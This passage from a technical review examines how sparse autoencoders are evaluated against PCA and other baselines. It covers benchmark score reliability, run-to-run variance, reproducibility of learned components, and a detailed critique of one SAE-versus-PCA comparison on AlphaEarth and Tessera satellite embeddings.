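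Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, accepts that current tools have trouble separating trained dictionaries from matched baselines, and identifies another problem with causal tests. Researchers often delete a component at the token where it is most active and measure how much the model's predictions change, but which token that is depends on the dictionary. Noël trained six TopK SAEs from the same initial values, two of them with soft-frozen decoders. Between a pair of these SAEs, the same component was most active at the same token only 13.9% of the time, compared with 3.5% by chance.

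In Gemma-2-2B, 7.6% of the variation in these deletion effects seemed to come from dictionaries giving different results for particular components. When Noël measured every SAE at the same tokens, this share fell to about zero. A comparison of deletion effects between SAEs and PCA should therefore also choose tokens by a rule that favors neither method.

### Artificial activations with known features

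Nobody has a complete list of a language model's features, so testing whether a dictionary finds the right ones requires artificial data. Korznikov and colleagues created 100-dimensional activations, each a sum of about 20 features from a set of 3,200 with random directions. They gave the SAEs the correct width and L0.

When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. Only 3 of the 3,200 features matched a component of the BatchTopK SAE with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The task was solvable, since a TopK SAE found 99.9% of the features.

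In a more realistic version, the most common features occurred in 6% of activations and the rarest in about three per million. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered only 7 to 9%.

These percentages count every feature equally, although the SAEs recovered almost only the common ones. At the frequencies used, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature occurrences, and the most common 43% for nearly 99%. An SAE that finds 8% of the features may therefore have found the ones responsible for most of the variance. This cannot explain the result with equally common features, so that result is stronger evidence that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee the right dictionary. However, the artificial data has more active features per dimension than real SAE codes, with 20 active features in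 100 dimensions compared with 160 active components in 2,304.

SynthSAEBench, a larger test by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, has 16,384 features with more realistic relations between them. About two thirds of the features are arranged in trees, with more specific features below more general ones. A specific feature can be active only if the general feature above it is active, and features directly below the same general feature are never active together. Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on it at an L0 of 20. The last column gives the cosine similarity between each true feature and its closest component, averaged over all features.

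| Design | Variance explained | Average similarity to true features |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 |

They present this as further evidence that SAEs can reconstruct well without finding the features. But the designs rank in the same order in both columns, and at an L0 of 100 only two nearly tied designs switch places. At equal L0, variance explained was therefore a good guide to which SAE had found more, though a poor measure of how much each had found. The earlier experiments by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed that this may not hold when the chosen L0 is well below the true one.

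### Do the task scores track the known features?

Chanin also used SynthSAEBench to test the scores themselves. He trained 35 SAEs with 4,096 components, covering five designs at seven L0 values, and built artificial versions of three SAEBench tasks. He then calculated the rank correlation between each score and how closely the SAE's components matched the true features.

Sparse probing did reasonably well, with correlations of 0.48 to 0.87 for features common enough for the SAEs to learn. But its scores reached a ceiling with 16 components, when nearly every SAE detected single features with over 99% accuracy even though the SAEs' average match to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

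Two scores failed. Targeted probe perturbation had a correlation of −0.03 at its usual setting of ten deleted components. Spurious correlation removal had a correlation of 0.65 with ten deletions but −0.64 with 500. Even with ten deletions, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than a perfect SAE built from the true features and their exact weights.

Both scores also fell during training on Gemma-2-2B. With 50 or more deletions, targeted probe perturbation declined in all four SAEs that Chanin followed for 1.5 billion tokens. Spurious correlation removal declined in two of them even with ten deletions. A falling score could be accurate, since longer training might worsen some faults, such as absorption. The perfect SAE's low rank is harder to explain if the scores are accurate.

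Chanin recommends that researchers drop both scores. This weakens two of SAEBench's results. Spurious correlation removal was part of the evidence that wider dictionaries separate concepts less well, and Matryoshka SAEs led on five scores, including both of these. The absorption and RAVEL results are unaffected.

The 35 SAEs differ in L0 as well as design, so some of these correlations may come from L0 rather than quality. A stricter test would calculate them separately at each L0. Chanin could not test autointerp or RAVEL in this setup, because both need real text.

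### How much a score varies between runs

To measure the noise in each test, Chanin ran it five times on the same public SAE with 65,000 components, changing only the test's random seed. The seed determines, for example, which components or examples the test samples. If s is the standard deviation over the five runs, a difference between two SAEs that were each scored once is reliable at the 95% level only if it exceeds

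2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s.

The factor of √2 is there because both scores are noisy, and 2.78 replaces the usual 1.96 because five runs give only a rough estimate of s.

| Score | Average | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Probing on 113 datasets, one component | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, final score | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Standard probing, five components | 0.852 | 0.012 |
| Autointerp | 0.839 | 0.016 |
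| Standard probing, one component | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 deletions | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 500 deletions | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 deletions | 0.094 | 0.083 |

The autointerp figure is for 1,000 components. In Chanin's tests with only 200, the standard deviation was 0.005 to 0.012, so the smallest reliable difference is about 0.02 to 0.05. We therefore can't tell whether the autointerp scores of 0.88 and 0.90 in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reflect a real difference.

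Averaging several runs helps. With three runs per SAE, the formula gives a threshold of about 2.3s, and with five about 1.5s. (The audit prints 1.6s and 1.0s, which don't follow from its own formula.)

These thresholds don't include the variation from retraining the SAE. To measure that, Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE, each with three seeds, and scored them at several points in training. He then split the variation in each score into the parts due to variant, seed and point in training.

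| Score | Between variants | Between training seeds | Between points in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 39% | 0% | 61% |
| Probing on 113 datasets, one component | 27% | 8% | 65% |
| RAVEL, final score | 25% | 26% | 49% |
| Autointerp | 16% | 11% | 72% |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 deletions | 9% | 45% | 46% |
| Standard probing, one component | 5% | 71% | 24% |

On standard probing with one component, the training seed affected the score far more than the variant did. Chanin examined 34 scores, and only 7 showed a clear difference between variants. Four of those seven measure reconstruction or the share of live components.

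Different scores also ranked these similar SAEs almost independently, with an average rank correlation of +0.08. For four very different SAEs, two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka with different L0 values, the average was +0.44. Each average comes from only four SAEs, and many of the scores are the same test with different settings. Still, the results suggest the choice of score is most likely to determine which method ranks first when the methods are similar. SAEs and PCA differ much more than two versions of one SAE, so different scores may rank them more consistently. But scores that treat dense and sparse codes differently could disagree.

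### Whether the same components return

Repeated training runs may produce the same score with different components. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations with different seeds. They counted a component as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a component with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. The average component reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs, but many reappeared in nearly all of them and a smaller group in almost none.

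The unstable components contributed little. Gerasimov and colleagues deleted four times as many unstable components as stable ones, to allow for the unstable ones' lower frequency, but deleting the stable ones still damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more. The unstable components from different runs also lay in much the same lower-dimensional region. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that the runs often find the same region but different directions within it.

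SAEs also need more data to learn reproducible components than to reconstruct activations well. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations with a reference trained on 500 million. By 25 million, reconstruction was generally very close to that of the reference. For Gemma-2-2B, the next table gives the share of SAE components with a close match in the reference, defined as a cosine similarity above 0.7 for both the encoder and the decoder direction.

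| Design | 5 million | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 2% | 17% | 29% |
| ReLU | 28% | 41% | 47% |

Even these figures may be too high for independent runs. Two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print have the same index in both dictionaries. With thousands of components, this is very unlikely unless both SAEs started from the same initial values.

A shared starting point can make a method look stable when it isn't. *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) examined the archetypal SAEs of Fel and colleagues, which build each component as a weighted average of reference points, usually k-means centres. Fel and colleagues reported that different runs produce very similar dictionaries, but every run started from the same centres, so the dictionaries were identical before training. When Brzozowski and Chung used random starting points in Pythia-160M,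 the average cosine distance (one minus cosine similarity) between runs was about 0.35 after 50 million tokens, compared with about 0.17 for ordinary TopK SAEs.

Brzozowski and Chung also found that cosine similarity exaggerates agreement if the activations have a large mean. All cluster centres then point partly along the mean, so even different centres look similar. In Pythia-160M, the average similarity between different centres was 0.36 before they subtracted the mean and 0.002 afterwards. Anyone comparing the stability of k-means and SAEs should therefore subtract the mean first.

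Interpreting average similarities also requires a chance level for comparison, because two large random dictionaries always contain some fairly similar pairs. With 16,384 random components in 768 dimensions, the closest match to a given direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.15. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* finds that, with limited training, the similarity between runs can stay within 1.5% of the chance level even when reconstruction seems to have converged.

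Changes to the SAE's design can improve reproducibility. In *Aligned Training* (2026), Brzozowski and Chung fix the dot product of each encoder direction and its component at 1, which leaves fewer ways for training runs to produce different dictionaries.

### Setting seeds and error bars

An SAE's score can vary with the initial values, the order of the training data, the sample of text and the test's random choices. Brzozowski and Chung point out that some stability studies vary only the initial values and others only the order of the data, so their results aren't comparable. Varying all four together shows how much a result would change if someone repeated the whole experiment, while varying them separately helps find the cause of the variation.

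Repeating the test on one trained SAE cannot replace training more SAEs. With S independent training runs and E tests of each, the variance of the average score is

(training variance)/S + (test variance)/(S × E).

More tests reduce only the second term. In the table of frozen baselines, the fully trained SAE's probing score has a standard deviation of 0.026 over three runs. If another method's score varied as much, each method would need about eight runs for an observed difference of 0.03 to be significant at the 95% level.

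PCA has no initial values to choose, and an exact fit always gives the same result on the same activations. But a different sample of text gives different activations, and therefore different components. Suppose two principal components have true variances λ₁ and λ₂, and we fit PCA to n independent activations. For large n and roughly normal data, the squared sine of the angle by which sampling error rotates one towards the other is on average about

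λ₁λ₂ / (n(λ₁ − λ₂)²).

If the variances differ by 1%, the typical rotation is about 6 degrees with a million activations and about 18 degrees with 100,000. If they differ by only 0.1%, the individual directions are essentially arbitrary even with a million activations. Tokens from the same document are related, so the effective sample size is smaller than the number of tokens.

Rotating two principal components that have almost the same variance hardly affects the variance they explain together, but it can change any score computed for single components, such as autointerp or probing. The leading components usually have well-separated variances and are stable. Later components have variances that are close together, so they may be no more reproducible than an SAE's unstable components.

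Getting an error bar for PCA requires refitting it on several samples of documents. Since PCA needs relatively little data, the samples usually don't have to overlap. K-means and ICA also need new initial values for each refit. If every method uses the same samples and test documents, one can compute the error bar from the differences between methods on each sample, which removes variation that affects all methods equally.

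Matching principal components between samples also needs a different rule, because reversing a component's sign doesn't change the PCA reconstruction. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) ignores the sign when matching principal components but keeps it for SAEs, whose weights cannot be negative.

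## One published comparison examined quantity by quantity

In November 2026, Benson and colleagues compared three SAE designs with PCA, ICA, NMF, raw dimensions and a frozen decoder, all at an L0 of about 16. They decomposed two sets of satellite embeddings, AlphaEarth and Tessera, which summarise a year of observations of each pixel of land so that people can map crops or forests without processing the images. AlphaEarth has 64 numbers per pixel and also draws on the surrounding pixels, while Tessera has 128 and uses only the pixel's own record.

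### Equal and unequal quantities

The table covers AlphaEarth. BatchTopK is the SAE design that reconstructed best, and the frozen decoder is the same design with fixed random components.

| Quantity | BatchTopK SAE | Frozen decoder | PCA | Equal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 16.1 | 16.3 | 16 | Nearly |
| Width | 1,024 | 1,024 | 16 | No |
| Stored parameters | 132,160 | 132,096 | 1,088 | No |
| Learned parameters | 132,160 | 66,560 | 1,088 | No |
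| Bits to name 16 active components | 116 | 116 | 0 | No |
| Distinct training pixels | 409 million | 409 million | 100,000 | No |
| Encoder | One trained pass | One trained pass | Exact projection | No |
| Variance formula | Total | Total | Total | Yes |
| Runs | 3 | 3 | 1 | No |

The SAE stores 121 times as many numbers as PCA. Shrinking it to match is impossible, because an SAE with 1,088 parameters would have only seven components, fewer than the 16 that should be active.

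The difference in training is even larger. Each SAE trained for 50,000 steps of about 78,000 pixels, or 3.9 billion in total, so it used each pixel about nine times. By the operation counts given earlier for language models, this takes almost four million times as much computation as fitting PCA. But more data would hardly have changed PCA's score, because it had about 1,600 pixels per dimension, each from a different place.

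All methods use the total formula, with the mean subtracted in the denominator. No single direction seems to dominate AlphaEarth. Rahman, Barrett and Last (2026) report in *Characterizing AlphaEarth Embedding Geometry for Agentic Environmental Reasoning* that the first principal component holds only 17.6% of the variance in the continental United States. On Tessera, Benson and colleagues first scale every dimension to the same variance, so any 16 of its 128 raw dimensions should explain about 16/128, or 12.5%, of the total variance. The published figure is 12.4%. Because this raw baseline follows from the scaling, it provides no information about the embedding.

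Random variation is not a concern for the main result. The standard deviation between SAE runs is at most 0.007, and the three frozen decoders differ by at most 0.012.

### Why ICA and PCA have the same score

The next table gives the variance explained at an L0 of about 16. Adaptive PCA keeps the 16 largest weights on each pixel.

| Method | AlphaEarth | Tessera |
|---|---|---|
| Raw dimensions | 0.325 | 0.124 |
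| NMF | 0.684 | 0.503 |
| ICA | 0.696 | 0.519 |
| PCA | 0.696 | 0.519 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.775 | 0.534 |
| Adaptive PCA | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| ReLU SAE | 0.934 | 0.828 |
| Matryoshka SAE | 0.970 | 0.914 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 0.973 | 0.919 |

ICA ties with PCA because the algorithm first uses PCA to reduce the data to 16 dimensions, and then only changes the directions within that space. If D holds the 16 principal components and A is any invertible 16 × 16 matrix, then

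(DA)(A⁻¹z) = Dz.

The new components DA with the new weights A⁻¹z give the same reconstruction. When every component is active on every pixel, reconstruction error depends only on the space the components span, so it can't be used to tell whether one set of directions in that space is easier to interpret than another.

The same argument applies to the other two dense baselines, NMF and the 16 raw dimensions. Benson and colleagues compute NMF codes by least squares, so both baselines project each pixel onto a fixed 16-dimensional space. PCA finds the best such space for its training data, so neither could have beaten it by more than sampling error. PCA is therefore the only one of the study's four dense baselines needed to judge reconstruction.

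The choice of directions affects the variance explained when a method selects which ones to use for each pixel. The 64 raw dimensions and the 64 principal components span the same space, but keeping the 16 largest weights per pixel explains 71% of AlphaEarth's variance with the raw dimensions and 88% with the principal components. The study doesn't apply this test to 64 independent components, which would give ICA a separate score.

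### What the frozen decoder can separate

Benson and colleagues use the frozen decoder to split the SAE's advantage into the part that comes from choosing directions and the part that comes from learning them. On AlphaEarth, choosing among 1,024 random directions raises the variance explained from 0.696 to 0.775, and learning the directions raises it to 0.973. By this account, choice contributes 29% of the total gain. On Tessera it contributes only 4%, and they conclude that the whole advantage there comes from training.

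Adaptive PCA's choice of components alone closes 67% of the gap on AlphaEarth and 50% on Tessera, much more than the frozen decoder closes. The frozen decoder's figure is lower because it adds choice but also replaces PCA's fitted directions with random ones, which reconstruct worse. The difference between its score and PCA's is the net effect of both changes.

On each of three wider embeddings, the frozen decoder explains less variance than PCA, even though it can use different directions for different inputs while PCA uses the same ones for all.

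| Embedding | d | L0 | SAE | Frozen decoder | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copernicus-FM | 768 | 16 | 0.874 | 0.124 | 0.676 |
| OlmoEarth | 768 | 16 | 0.650 | 0.153 | 0.295 |
| MMEarth | 320 | 18 | 0.641 | 0.328 | 0.355 |
| Copernicus-FM | 768 | 185 | 0.952 | 0.490 | 0.931 |
| OlmoEarth | 768 | 185 | 0.870 | 0.598 | 0.785 |
| MMEarth | 320 | 84 | 0.809 | 0.639 | 0.697 |

Subtracting PCA's score from the frozen decoder's would put the contribution of choice at −0.55 on Copernicus-FM at an L0 of 16. A negative contribution makes no sense, because being able to choose cannot make the best available reconstruction worse.

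Comparing the frozen decoder with the trained SAE is cleaner, because the two have the same width, L0 and training data. But the difference between their results still depends on both the quality of the directions and the quality of the encoder. O'Neill and colleagues proved that a one-pass encoder can miss good codes. Only the trained SAE can adjust its directions to compensate.

A rough and somewhat optimistic estimate suggests that much of the frozen decoder's shortfall on AlphaEarth may come from its encoder. Benson and colleagues mention that the closest of 1,024 random directions in 64 dimensions has an absolute cosine similarity of about 0.41 with a given direction. Subtracting the projection onto that closest direction removes 0.41², or about 17%, of the squared length. If matching pursuit found an equally good direction at each of 16 steps, it would leave 0.83¹⁶, or about 5%. The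 frozen decoder leaves 22% and the best SAE leaves 3%. The estimate is optimistic because it allows negative weights.

On Tessera, the same calculation leaves about 23%, because random directions match less well in 128 dimensions. The best SAE leaves 8%, so learned directions clearly help there.

Two smaller differences also put the frozen decoder at a disadvantage. First, its offset stays at zero, while the trained SAE learns one. AlphaEarth embeddings all have length 1, and the published errors imply a variance of about 0.895, so the mean accounts for roughly a tenth of the average squared length. The frozen decoder has to reconstruct the mean from its 16 active components. If it does this about as well as it reconstructs the rest, adding an offset would lower its unexplained variance from 22% to about 20%. Second, its random directions don't depend on the data. *Sanity Checks for Sparse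 Autoencoders* also tests random directions drawn using the covariance of the activations, which point more often where the data vary.

### An L0 of 16 in 64 dimensions

Sixteen active components are equal in number to a quarter of AlphaEarth's dimensions. A quarter of Gemma-2-2B's activation dimensions would be 576 components, far more than anyone would want to read for one token.

The SAE saves a modest number of bits. *Earth Embeddings* (2026) lists both datasets at 8 bits per number, so an AlphaEarth pixel takes 512 bits. With 7 bits per weight, the SAE's code takes 116 + 112 = 228 bits, or 45% of the original. Adaptive PCA could keep 21 components in the same space at 8 bits per weight. Going from 8 to 16 components raised its score from 0.75 to 0.88, or 0.016 per component. Later components cannot add more than that, so five more would bring the score to at most about 0.96. The SAE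 probably stays ahead at equal bits, but possibly by only about a percentage point. Fixed PCA could keep 28 components, which the study did not test.

An L0 of 16 is a quarter of AlphaEarth's dimensions but only an eighth of Tessera's, which accounts for much of the difference between the two datasets. With an eighth of the dimensions active, adaptive PCA explains 0.75 of AlphaEarth and 0.72 of Tessera. With a quarter active, it explains 0.88 and 0.86. *Earth embeddings are decomposable records of the land surface* (Young and Keshav, 2026) instead holds this share equal, with 8 active components for AlphaEarth and 16 for Tessera. Benson and colleagues also recommend choosing the share first when working with a new embedding.

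The data may have fewer than 16 dimensions locally. Rahman and colleagues estimate that AlphaEarth embeddings in the continental United States vary along only about 10 directions around any point. These directions change from place to place. The leading local direction has an average absolute cosine similarity of 0.17 with the leading national one, compared with about 0.10 for random directions (they print 0.125, but their formula gives 0.10). A method that adapts to each region could therefore do well with 16 components, even if one PCA for the whole world cannot.

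Studies of single regions support this. *From Landslide Conditioning Factors to Satellite Embeddings* (2026) reports that 13 principal components explain 90% of AlphaEarth's variance in Hong Kong and in Nantou County, Taiwan, and about 15 do in Emilia, Italy. *From Foundation Embeddings to Cropland Maps* (2026) reports that about 15 also explain 90% in Maine. Worldwide, 16 components explain only 70%.

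This suggests a baseline with the same number of parameters as the SAE, made by sorting the pixels into 121 clusters and fitting 16 principal components in each. Naming the cluster would take 7 bits instead of 116, and the cluster means would already account for the differences between clusters. If the world's land were divided into 121 regions, they would average over a million square kilometres each, so they would vary more than Hong Kong or Maine. It is still quite possible that such a baseline would come close to the SAE.

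### Concept and downstream scores

Benson and colleagues also test whether single components match concepts on published maps, such as forest, water or cropland. They sort the map classes into 20 groups and count a component as aligned with a group if it detects one of the group's classes with an AUROC of at least 0.65. A component also counts as aligned if its weights on one of those classes are consistently low.

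Raw AlphaEarth dimensions align with a median of 12 groups, and principal components with a median of 9. By contrast, 88% of the Matryoshka SAE's components align with at most one group. The frozen decoder shows the same apparent improvement, at 89%, although it leaves over seven times as much variance unexplained as the SAE.

Sparsity alone can produce this result. If a component is active on a fraction p of a class's pixels and nowhere else, its AUROC is 0.5 + p/2, so it must be active on at least 30% of them to reach 0.65. With 16 of 1,024 components active on each pixel, the average component is active on 1.6% of all pixels. Most components therefore cannot align with a broad class like forest, whatever they represent. Of the Matryoshka components, 80% align with no group.

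The comparison with PCA is also no longer at equal L0. PCA keeps 16 components for reconstruction but all 64 for the concept scores, and all 64 are active on every pixel. Scoring adaptive PCA with 16 active components would show how much of the contrast comes from sparsity.

The next table lists variance explained and two other scores. Coverage is the number of map classes, out of 159, that at least one component detects with an AUROC of 0.60. The location score is higher when the places where a component is strongly active are close together.

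| Method | Variance explained | Coverage | Location score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw dimensions | 0.325 | 151 | 0.009 |
| PCA | 0.696 | 153 | 0.009 |
| ICA | 0.696 | 149 | 0.009 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.775 | 129 | 0.102 |
| ReLU SAE | 0.934 | 111 | 0.125 |
| Matryoshka SAE | 0.970 | 146 | 0.134 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 0.973 | 140 | 0.140 |

PCA covers the most classes, and the ReLU SAE covers fewer than the frozen decoder despite reconstructing much better. The location score agrees more closely with reconstruction, but a high value isn't necessarily desirable, because a component for cropland in general should be active on several continents.

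The largest SAE components seem to be regional. In the Matryoshka SAE, six components account for 40% of the total squared weight, and five of the six leading principal components have their closest match among these six SAE components. Because SAE weights here are non-negative, each of the six covers only one end of a principal component, and so mainly one part of the world.

The downstream test measures whether the code helps predict where a model will make large errors. Benson and colleagues train a model to predict tree height in some places, apply it elsewhere, and rank the new pixels by their distance from the training pixels. On AlphaEarth, distances between SAE codes ranked the errors better than distances between raw embeddings in 77 of 88 tests, with a median gain of 0.17 in rank correlation. Distances between untrained random codes ranked them better than raw embeddings in 75 tests,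 with a median gain of 0.19. On Tessera, the gain was 0.21 with the SAE and only 0.07 with the random code. For elevation, the SAE brought almost no gain on either dataset. Benson and colleagues did not try PCA codes.

Other work also shows that variance explained is a weak guide to usefulness. In *From Foundation Embeddings to Cropland Maps*, a classifier reached 90.2% accuracy with two principal components and 92.3% with all 64, and even the last components, which have almost no variance, helped. In *Slum Detection and Density Mapping with AlphaEarth Foundations* (2026), 32 components explain 98.1% of the variance, but including the last eight of the 64 sharply improved one model's estimates of slum density.

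Young and Keshav have stronger evidence that particular SAE components are useful. Deleting 32 components associated with fire reduced a burn classifier's accuracy by 19 percentage points, while deleting random sets of 32 had almost no effect. But the random sets came from the same trained dictionary, so the test does not show that a frozen decoder would lack such components. Individual components changed between training runs, and their median cosine similarity to the best match in another run was 0.63. The average direction of the fire components stayed nearly the same.

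### What the comparison establishes

At an L0 of 16, trained SAEs reconstruct both datasets better than any fixed set of 16 directions could, and better than adaptive PCA, which chooses principal components separately for each pixel. The best SAE leaves less than a quarter as much variance unexplained as adaptive PCA does on AlphaEarth, and less than a third as much on Tessera. Increasing the SAE's width from 512 to 2,048 changes its score by less than 0.01, so the result does not depend on the exact width.

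The study doesn't show how much of this advantage requires learned directions, especially on AlphaEarth, or whether the SAE would beat a clustered PCA with as many parameters. It also doesn't show that SAE components are easier to interpret than principal components at equal sparsity. Training a narrow SAE and running matching pursuit on the frozen dictionary would help show how much the learned directions matter. Neither test would need much compute, since the median AlphaEarth SAE took 22 minutes to train on one GPU.
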